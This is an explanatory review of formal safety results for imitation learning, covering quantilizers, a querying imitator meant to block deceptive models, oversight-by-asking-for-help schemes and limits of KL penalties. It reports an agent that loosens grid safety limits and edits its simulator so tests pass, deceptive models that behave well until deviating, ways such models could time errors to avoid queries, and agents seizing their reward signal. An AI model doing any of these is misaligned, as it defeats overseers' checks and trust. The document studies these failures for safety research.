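# Formal safety guarantees for imitation learning: quantilizers and the work of Michael Cohen and colleagues

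## Proofs about a single choice: imitation and the quantilizer

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy recorded behaviour, usually that of people, instead of giving it a goal to maximize. It interests AI safety researchers because a system that exactly copies a trusted person should be about as safe as that person. Two bodies of work turn this idea into theorems. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a design called the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda published proofs about an imitator that learns while it acts. Taylor's theorems concern a single choice and assume that the system already knows how likely the trusted person would be to take each action.

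### Proxy goals and hidden costs

The usual alternative to copying is to write down a goal and let the system search for whatever achieves it best. This goal, the *proxy utility*, gives every action a score but leaves out some of what the designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. *Hidden cost* is harm that the proxy does not count. If a trading plan scores 10 and does 1,000 worth of damage to other people, its hidden cost is 1,000.

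A capable optimizer can choose such plans without malice, because they often score well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer falls below a safety threshold unless the designers convey an enormous amount of information about what they want. A policy chosen with no information at all does no worse than the threshold. The proof assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another or, in an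 extended version, that the same is true between clusters of similar outcomes. Real preferences have more structure, so the theorem is better evidence of how the failure works than of how likely it is.

An exact imitator never searches for such plans. It chooses each action with the same probability as the person or policy it copies, called the *demonstrator*. If the demonstrator makes a ruinous trade once in 10,000 choices, the imitator does so at the same rate. It also trades no better than the demonstrator, so researchers have looked for something between copying and maximizing. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for some proxy and some strength of restraint, an optimizer held near a harmless starting policy does better than that policy.

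Nearness can be defined with a ratio bound or with KL divergence. Both compare a policy with a *base distribution*, the set of action probabilities, usually a human's, that an optimizer has to stay close to. A *ratio bound* limits how many times likelier the policy can make any action than the base distribution does. Suppose the base distribution gives two actions 50% each and a new policy gives them 90% and 10%. The largest ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the policy satisfies a ratio bound of 2. *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of these ratios, taken under the new policy, which is 0.53 bits here. This average can be small even when an unlikely action has a very large ratio. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto an action with a base probability of one in a million, that action becomes 10,000 times likelier, but the KL divergence is only 0.12 bits.

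### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A *q-quantilizer* ranks the available actions by proxy utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and picks at random from the actions it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the cutoff falls within a group of actions with equal proxy utility, it keeps just enough of their probability to reach q. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer over human trading plans picks a random plan from the top-ranked tenth of what the human might have done. A quantilizer with q = 1 is an exact imitator, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions the demonstrator might conceivably take.

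Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) for the hidden cost, which is zero or more. The guarantee takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, since scaling a fraction q up to a whole multiplies each probability by at most 1/q.

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a), by multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up.

So the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, which is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is or which actions carry it. The second line assumes the cost is never negative.

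To illustrate the guarantee, suppose that under the base distribution 90% of plans score 1, 9.99% score 3, and 0.01% score 10 but have a hidden cost of 1,000.

| Policy | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.01% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 3.1 | 10 | −6.9 |
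| Maximizer | 100% | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds less than a tenth of a point to the score and nine points to the hidden cost. The best setting in this example is exactly 0.1, and anything below about 0.05 is worse than plain imitation. The designers cannot know this in advance, because they do not see the last two columns. But if they can vouch for some ceiling k on the demonstrator's average hidden cost, they are guaranteed a result of at least the expected score minus k/q. With k = 0.1, the 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee. If they can vouch only for k = 0.3, that quantilizer guarantees only 0.007, while imitation guarantees 0.9 and becomes the better choice.

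The ratio bound matters a good deal here, because a limit on KL divergence alone would allow much more harm. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 3.3 bits from the base. Among all policies within 3.3 bits, the one with the highest expected score picks the harmful plan about 29% of the time, which gives an expected hidden cost of around 285. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the two measures in one family. A penalty on the largest ratio yields a quantilizer, while a KL penalty multiplies each plan's base probability by an exponential function of the plan's score.

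### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal among policies whose expected hidden cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, whatever the hidden cost is. No policy P with this guarantee can make an action a* more than 1/q times as likely as the demonstrator D does. If it did, an adversary who chose the hidden cost after seeing P could assign a cost of 1/D(a*) to a* and zero to every other action. The demonstrator's expected cost would then be 1, while P's would be P(a*)/D(a*), which is more than 1/q.

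Any policy that satisfies the guarantee must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these caps by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

Best-of-10 sampling, in which a system draws ten plans from an imitator and carries out the one with the highest score, has the same ratio bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten draws, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the imitator. In the example above, the expected hidden cost is also about the same. But 35% of the time all ten plans score 1, and the average result is 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the quantilizer.

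The adversary can do even more damage through actions the demonstrator never takes, because an unlimited cost there adds nothing to the demonstrator's average. A policy that gives any probability to such an action therefore has no lower bound on its performance. Carey (2019) includes this case in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which restates Taylor's theorems with proofs. The result rules out some natural-looking compromises, such as maximizing a weighted sum of score and human-likeness. A system that does this tends to settle on one action, and where the actions form a continuum, any one of them has probability zero under the base.

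More recent work uses the same kind of opponent with a different assumption about the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that proxy and true reward are positively correlated over the situations a base policy meets, and proves a lower bound on how much a policy that stays close to the base improves true reward. One of its examples is a driving policy that gets a high proxy reward by stopping indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. Their solution amounts to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and, as in Taylor's setting, nothing limits the damage in situations the reference policy never reaches. The correlation assumption can be the harder one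 to meet. In the worked example, the correlation between score and true value is slightly negative (about −0.09) because the rare harmful plans dominate it, so these theorems do not apply. Quantilizing at 0.1 still nearly doubles the imitator's result.

### When hidden effects can also be good

Taylor's proof assumes that hidden effects are harmful. Carey drops this assumption. The true value of an action is its proxy score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative, and the designers know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the demonstrations. In other words, the designers may leave things out of the proxy, but the demonstrations must then show them. The best policy depends on how positive and how negative the hidden reward can be.

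If the hidden effect has an upper limit c but no lower limit, some quantilizer still has the best guarantee, counting plain imitation as the quantilizer with q = 1. But the guarantee drops to the expected score minus k/q minus (1/q − 1)c. In the worked example with k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 per plan lowers the guarantee from 2.0 to about −7, while imitation still guarantees 1.1. The guarantee falls because benefits on most of the demonstrator's plans can offset a much larger harm on one of them, and the quantilizer may make that harm ten times as likely while keeping none of the extra benefit.

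If the hidden reward has a lower limit, −c, but no upper one, quantilizing loses its advantage. A maximizer guarantees the highest score minus c, an imitator guarantees the demonstrator's average score minus k, and no policy can guarantee more than the larger of the two. (Carey's theorem as printed says that each figure is an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee, but the proof supports this only for the larger.) In the worked example, the maximizer's guarantee of 8 is by far the best when c = 2, but the imitator's is better when c = 1,000.

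If hidden reward has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has an expected-value guarantee. Suppose the demonstrator picks each of two actions half the time, and an imitator picks them 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. The adversary gives the slightly over-used action a hidden reward of −1,000,000 and the other +1,000,000. The demonstrator's average is zero, but the imitator loses 2,000 on average, and the adversary can make this loss as large as it likes by increasing both numbers. More demonstrations shrink an imitator's errors, but a finite number will hardly ever remove them completely, so an imitator that learns from them will hardly ever have this guarantee. A weaker guarantee holds if hidden reward always lies between −B and +B and the imitator's probabilities for any set of actions are off by at most ε. The imitator then does at most 2Bε worse than the demonstrator on average.

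Which of these settings fits depends on the task. The unlimited setting seems closest for a fully general, autonomous system, because small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, good or bad. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. The original assumption is more plausible for narrower tasks. For these, it is enough that a modest improvement on the human is worth having, that everything important appears in either the score or the demonstrations, and that selecting for score does not make large unseen benefits rarer. The results of Carey's tests in three simulated environments did not follow the theory closely, and the quantilizers did best relative to imitation in a task where they had no guarantee.

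### Objections to one-shot quantilizing

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it is only useful if that distribution is a good one. A robot that quantilizes over random motor commands will mostly twitch, and it would need an extremely small q to make coffee. A random base distribution can also favour power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many kinds of decision rule favour whichever set of outcomes is larger, under most settings of their goals. In their Pac-Man example, one outcome is death and two are survival, so a uniformly random choice among outcomes keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three. They count keeping options open in this way as a form of power-seeking, and a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution starts with that bias.

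The obvious remedy is to learn the base distribution from people. MIRI points out that a system that only aims to be good enough might build a maximizer to do its work, but a quantilizer based on human behavior will rarely do so if humans rarely would. Yet a very accurate model of a person may predict one action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to select from. One suggestion is to vary the circumstances slightly, such as the order of the options or the temperature of the room, and collect the resulting choices. Some of these variations make the decision worse (a person who feels slightly too warm may choose not to bring a jacket). A language model trained on human text may also sometimes imitate someone careless or malicious, and selecting heavily for impressive results can make those samples more common. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the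 quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

A related limit is that the demonstrator must have some chance of doing the task well. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not by human methods. Its imitation of a human solver usually fails, and so does a quantilizer built on that imitation unless q is very small. If one sample in a million contains a solution, q has to be about one in a million, and the theorem then allows hidden cost to rise a millionfold. For tasks far beyond human ability, the bound still holds but is nearly useless unless the demonstrator's own rate of harm is extremely low.

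Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has raised cases in which a high proxy score always comes with a high hidden cost. If the plans scoring 3 in the worked example each carried a hidden cost of 10, imitation would yield 0.1 and the 0.1-quantilizer would yield −8. The guarantee would still hold, since the cost would rise from 1.1 to 11, exactly the tenfold increase it allows, but the system would do far worse than the person it learned from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar numerical example with an optimizer restricted in a different way. The base policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy's errors lie close to the base policy, the restricted optimizer reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04.

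Fixing that requires a better proxy, whatever the value of q. Even when good plans exist, mediocre plans will far outnumber them if q is too large, and only extreme, harmful plans will remain if q is too small. One proposal is to design the task so that there is certain to be a safe way to score well. For example, if the goal is to make a single paperclip and the designers leave wire and simple tools within reach, many ordinary plans probably rank near the top.

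A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth, because the very best scores are the least trustworthy. In the original example, dropping the plans that score 10 would raise the result from 2.0 to 3.0, but this works because the harmful plans happen to have the highest scores. Against an adversary who can choose which plans are harmful, the trimmed policy guarantees slightly less than the quantilizer, so trimming requires some knowledge of where the proxy fails. The same discussion raises the possibility that a superintelligence could fill much of the top tenth with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. This would defeat a rule that counted plans, but a quantilizer weights plans by base probability, so extra variations add no weight as long as the candidates come from the imitator and not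 from the optimizer.

The most sweeping objection is that a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log2(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant. That limit is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. The optimizer can roughly match the quantilizer by using a pseudo-random number generator to list plans sampled from the base distribution. About one plan in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so the optimizer needs only about log2(1/q) bits to give the position of such a plan on the list. The quantilizer can match the optimizer if the base distribution gives any n-bit plan a probability of roughly one in 2^n. The best n-bit plan is then common enough that a quantilizer with q near that probability does at least as well. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found it unsatisfactory, so on this argument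 quantilizers fail too.

However, the comparison is about scores, while Taylor's guarantee is about harm. A base that weights plans by their length in bits is close to a base of random programs, which nobody would trust as a demonstrator. With a human base, the equivalence looks much less alarming. An optimizer with two bits of output can only choose among four sampled human plans, and no plan becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the human base, which is the same ratio bound that a 0.25-quantilizer has. This bound covers only the selected plan, not other effects of the machine that ranks the plans. A powerful search process running on real hardware might also affect the world directly, for example by disturbing neighbouring memory cells.

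## Proofs about learning while acting: the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

Taylor's quantilizer starts with the demonstrator's action probabilities, but a real imitator has to learn them from examples and makes mistakes along the way. In a task with many steps, one mistake can lead to others. A driving system that takes a wrong turn, for example, ends up on roads where it has never seen the demonstrator drive, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

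Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell quantified this problem in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes errors at a rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. In an episode of T steps, it may make up to T²ε errors, because it has T chances to make a first error and may then get every later step wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 errors in 100 steps but 1,000 errors in 1,000 steps, which no imitator could exceed. Later training methods did better, but the theory still assumed episodes after which the environment restarts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driving system that gets a new car after every crash. The assumption fails for a system with only one car, or for a sales representative who has lost a client's trust.

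Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator works without restarts and never stops learning. The method comes from a reinforcement learning agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020, which judged its options pessimistically to keep risky events unlikely.

### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, which may be infinitely long. Each model gives a probability to every action after any possible history. Each also has a prior weight, the probability that the model is the true one before any data come in. At every step the imitator does the following:

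1. It works out each model's posterior weight. This is the prior weight times the probabilities that the model gave to the demonstrator's past choices, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one. The imitator's own past actions do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and forms a *top set*. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
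3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability the imitator makes a query, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose the top set contains two models of a trader. The true model gives a ruinous trade a probability of 0.1% and an ordinary trade 99.9%. The other model is badly wrong and gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator makes the ruinous trade on its own 0.1% of the time, makes the ordinary one 10% of the time, and queries the demonstrator the remaining 89.9% of the time. When queried, the demonstrator makes the ruinous trade 0.1% of the time, so the total chance of ruin is about 0.19%. The false model causes many queries, but the risk is still less than twice what it would be if the demonstrator always acted.

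The same reasoning works for any number of models, and most of the proofs use it. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator by itself never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Queries add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, where θ is the query probability. So each action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. This factor is at most 2 and approaches 1 as queries become rare.

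### Assumptions and theorems

The first assumption, realizability, is that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. The list can be very broad, for example every computer program that outputs a policy, with more weight on shorter programs. Even so, Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. The second assumption is that α is well below w, the prior weight of the true model. The designers have to guess w, and the paper gives no general advice on how. The last two theorems below also require *fairness*, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A client who treats identical emails differently when software wrote them would violate fairness, as would an environment that responds to how fast the choices come.

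The other theorems depend on the true model staying in the top set. Theorem 2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, it stays there forever. This is because the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

Theorem 1 limits the queries. With |A| for the number of actions, and adding up over all future steps,

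E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The query probability must therefore shrink towards zero, although the total number of queries may still be infinite. For example, if θ falls as t^(−0.4), the sum of θ³ is finite but the sum of θ is infinite. The cube appears because Cohen and colleagues first prove a limit on the squared disagreement among the top models on data the imitator sees. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ and so adds a third factor.

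Theorem 4 compares whole histories. At each step the KL divergence between the imitator's action probabilities and the demonstrator's is at most log(1 + θ), which is less than θ, so the total is at most about the sum of the θ's. By Jensen's inequality, the average of θ over t steps is no more than the cube root of the average of θ³, which Theorem 1 limits to s/t. Multiplying by t gives a sum of at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3). The full statement, given that the true model stays in the top set, is

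KL over t steps ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

The divergence per step goes to zero, but the limit on the total keeps growing.

Theorem 5 is the safety result. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acted the whole time, and let x = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

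t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

Adding α/w, for the case in which the true model drops out, gives the total risk. The bound goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as one over the cube of log(1/p). It is this weak because Theorem 1 limits only the average number of queries, and the rare histories that contain the bad event might also have unusually many queries. Unlike a quantilizer's ratio bound, Theorem 5 does not limit the expected hidden cost, since a cost proportional to 1/p would grow faster than the bound shrinks. Its advantage over earlier imitation theory is that it still gives a guarantee when there is no limit on how bad an event can be.

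### The simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3^12, or about half a million, possible models. A client leaves when the record of recommendations favours some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1. With α set to 10^−14, the imitator made 487 queries on average in runs of 32,768 steps, and lost no client in any of 20 runs. No client wanted anything on about five steps in eight, and every model agreed on those steps, so the queries amount to roughly 4% of the recommendations.

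A rough calculation explains the number. A model that assigns probability 1/3 where the true probability is 2/3 falls behind by an average of a third of a bit with each answer about that client. It leaves the top set when it is about 46.5 bits behind, which takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The number of queries here depends on the logarithm of 1/α.

The proved bounds are much looser. The paper does not compare them with the simulation, but its settings can go straight into the formulas, with a uniform prior and 17 actions (16 recommendations and doing nothing):

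| Result | What it allows in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | The true model ever leaves the top set with probability at most 1 in 190 million |
| Theorem 1 | The cubed query probabilities add up to at most about 2 × 10^50 |
| Theorem 4 | It limits the divergence more than the trivial bound does only after more than 10^50 steps |
| Theorem 5 | It says something only about events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below roughly e^(−6 × 10^19) |

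Only the first of these is useful in a run of 32,768 steps. The choice of α only partly explains this. Even if α were as large as the prior weight, at which point Theorem 2 guarantees nothing, the limit in Theorem 1 would still be about 3 × 10^25. The theorems establish that an imitator of this kind exists and converges, but confidence in its behaviour over a realistic period has to come from elsewhere.

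### How many queries would deceptive models cause?

The toy example contains no model that behaves well for a long time and then goes wrong on purpose. Michael Cohen (2021) focused mainly on such models when he presented the work on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. "Inner alignment" refers to the worry that training may select a model with goals of its own. A deceptive model would predict the demonstrator correctly until a false prediction served its goals. The imitator defends itself by querying the demonstrator whenever such a model disagrees with the true one, which could take a great many queries.

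Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a hard case with N equally likely models, only one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, and nobody knows which, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false model disagrees with the rest and treats the right action as the catastrophic one. One model therefore disagrees with the other N − 1 on every decision, and only a query can settle whether it is right. The imitator needs about N queries, which is 1/w. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2^(−10^14), so this many queries would be infeasible. Cohen agreed that the number of queries could not grow more slowly than 1/w in this case, and added that the proved bound was worse.

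Cohen answered that the case is unrealistic at the start of learning, because most false models will mispredict the first few observations. Each query therefore removes a large share of them, and the true model's weight rises exponentially. The important quantity is the true model's weight after this phase, when the remaining false models all predict well, and it depends on how the true model compares with the deceptive ones. Christiano replied that, if so, the system's practical safety depends on a step that the theorem does not cover.

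Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, sketched an algorithm that makes this step explicit for a demonstrator who has two possible actions and always acts the same way in the same situation. It assumes that the deceptive models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a weight of at least δ. The algorithm discards every model with a weight below δ. It acts without a query only if the remaining models all predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, a margin that deceptive models could not produce alone. For the first log(1/ε) or so queries, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. After that, each removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ further queries are needed. If ε is 2^−40 and δ is 2^−50, the total is roughly 1,100 queries, whereas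 1/δ is about 10^15.

Christiano accepted this for deterministic demonstrators and guessed that a random one would increase the second term to (ε/δ)². But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. He also asked whether a system can safely stop and wait for an answer if many AI systems might do so at once.

Much of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is therefore an argument about ε/δ. Cohen's best guess was that honest models are simpler, and so have more prior weight. A deceptive model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate, so a program that does only the first should be shorter. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer, when written out by itself, than the whole program. A short program might generate a long one and then run it, and a deceptive model could compress its description of a human this way.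 If a deceptive model were 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there would also be something like 2^100 deceptive models at least as simple as the honest one, since one could pad the short program with useless bits. Abram Demski (2021) similarly wrote a few months later, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, that nobody knows how to prove that a model with its own goals must be more complex than one without. The exchange left open whether honest models are simpler, which determines whether the number of queries is small enough to be practical.

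Cohen's second reply concerned timing. A single query exposes every deceptive model that errs at that moment, whatever their combined weight. The models could exhaust the demonstrator's patience by spreading their errors out, but no individual model gains from doing its share. Christiano answered that a competent deceptive model would avoid any moment when a query was likely, which would spread the errors out anyway. Cohen responded that if α is small enough, a model can't wait for a moment when its error would go unqueried, because disagreement among the models itself triggers the query.

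Koen Holtman, another commenter, worked out what happens if α is too large. In his example, there are 10^10 models with equal weight and α is 10^−4, so the top set holds only 10,000 models and has a one-in-a-million chance of including the true one. If the false models all behave perfectly until they can kill the demonstrator, and then agree on doing so, the imitator acts without querying the demonstrator. With α below 10^−10, every model is in the top set and the imitator queries first.

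The proofs also assume a learner that keeps track of all the models. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, thought most of the danger lies in how gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent settles on one model that is easy to find, whereas the guarantee requires that the true model be able to block an action. One could train several networks and make a query when they disagree, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors. Kosoy was more hopeful, arguing that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense. Cohen claimed a solution only for the idealized learner, and Hubinger came to agree that the work was relevant when the claim was limited in this way.

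### Later work on asking for help

Later papers relax some of these assumptions, usually in exchange for others. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the top set without a demonstrator. Its system learns theories about the world and screens an agent's proposed actions. The system estimates an action's probability of harm as the highest that any theory in the top set gives, and blocks the action if this estimate exceeds a threshold. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never underestimates the true probability of harm. This result still assumes realizability, because the true theory must have positive prior weight.

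The method's main drawback is overcaution. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α near zero, the system blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. The test has 1,024 possible reward rules, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, towards the overcautious end of the range. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator could reduce the problem by showing which actions are harmless.

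Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no prior weights. They first show that, in general, any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the demonstrator never would. They then add two assumptions. The demonstrator's policy must belong to a known class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. And if the demonstrator's action is safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in similar ones, a condition they call local generalization. Under these assumptions, both the query rate and the total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the demonstrator, go to zero as the run gets longer.

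*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning reward where some errors are permanent. The system guesses the demonstrator's action, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the demonstrator took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help again. Over T steps, the number of queries and the shortfall in reward both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 queries with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

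These bounds avoid the enormous factor of 1/w, but for any rich description of the world the system would ask for help most of the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of recorded demonstrations could help a lot. Their theorem still requires the demonstrator's policy to be in the known class, and unlike Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's result, it requires the demonstrator to act deterministically. It also relies on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which they compare to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem.

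## Experiments, and a proof of failure, when an optimizer is built on an imitator

A quantilizer that selects from a learned imitator inherits the imitator's mistakes, and selecting for a high score might favour exactly those mistakes.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tried this in three simulated tasks, each with human demonstrations and a proxy reward:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What a reinforcement learner did |
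|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

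Carey built the quantilizers by ranking the demonstrations by proxy reward and training a neural network to copy only the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. An ordinary imitator learned from all the demonstrations. The reinforcement learner gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat the imitator, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which the results do not fully support.

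Of the three, Taylor's theorem covers only Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. The poor result there does not contradict the theorem, which limits a quantilizer's hidden cost but does not guarantee that it beats imitation. The trained networks were also rough approximations of quantilizers. The top 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 attempts in Hopper. In Hopper, the network moved each joint by the average of the movements it predicted. If half the demonstrators would push a joint forward and half back, this network does neither, so it can take actions that no demonstrator took and has no ratio bound.

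Selection probably helped in Hopper because the people who leaned further forward also tended to do better. The games show that a proxy that is a good guide among human attempts can be a bad one for an unrestricted optimizer. But they are too small to test the guarantee about rare harm, since a ruinous action that people take once in a million attempts would almost certainly be missing from a few thousand demonstrations.

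### Close to the imitator but far from the human

Developers of language models have mostly used a KL penalty instead of quantilizing. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalizing KL divergence from the predictive model. They hope that a policy close to the imitator is also close to the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this inference can fail.

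For example, suppose a human never takes some action, an imitator takes it 1% of the time, and an optimizer behaves exactly like the imitator. The human's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the optimizer's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the optimizer's divergence from the human is infinite, because the optimizer sometimes takes the action that the human never takes. Training an imitator only makes the human's divergence from the imitator small. This divergence is an average over the human's actions, so it barely increases when the imitator gives a little probability to actions the human never takes.

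With enough data, an imitator can rule out such actions in familiar situations, but a careful one cannot rule them out in new ones. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as a possible model of the human. A program that is n bits long has a prior weight of 2^−n. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, U the agent's utility function, and v any target below the highest expected utility that the agent's model of the world allows. Then there is a policy that beats the target and satisfies

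KL(policy ‖ imitator) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and ξ is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the history so far. The constant d accounts for the code that searches through policies.

To prove this, take any program that predicts the human and add an instruction to it: once E has happened, stop predicting the human and predict a policy that beats the target. Until E happens, the longer program makes the same predictions as the original, so no data can separate them. The instruction adds at most Δ bits, so the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Every program has a modified version like this. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict the reward-seeking policy. The imitator gives any sequence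 of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The theorem as printed in 2024 divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying. In nats this is also true, but about twice as loose.)

The optimizer incurs this KL divergence only once, no matter how long it keeps acting. It can also imitate perfectly until E happens, which leaves its whole KL budget available at that moment. The result holds however safe the human is. The theorem does not prove that the resulting policy is harmful, but Cohen and colleagues argue separately that near-maximal reward is often dangerous, for example because a capable agent could secure it by taking control of its own reward signal.

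More demonstrations help only by making new events more complex, and this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, even after 999 billion steps of data, a clock reaching step one trillion is a new event that a short program can recognize. The optimizer may have to wait a long time for such an event, and the proof does not establish how long.

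The size of Δ also matters. If the model gave a history a probability of 2^−1,000,000,000, specifying a target within 1% of the best takes roughly 50 bits, and the code for the search could easily take hundreds more. The theorem therefore does not show that a budget of 20 nats over a system's whole lifetime is unsafe. But developers usually set KL penalties per token or per response, and 10 nats per conversation comes to 10,000 nats over a thousand conversations.

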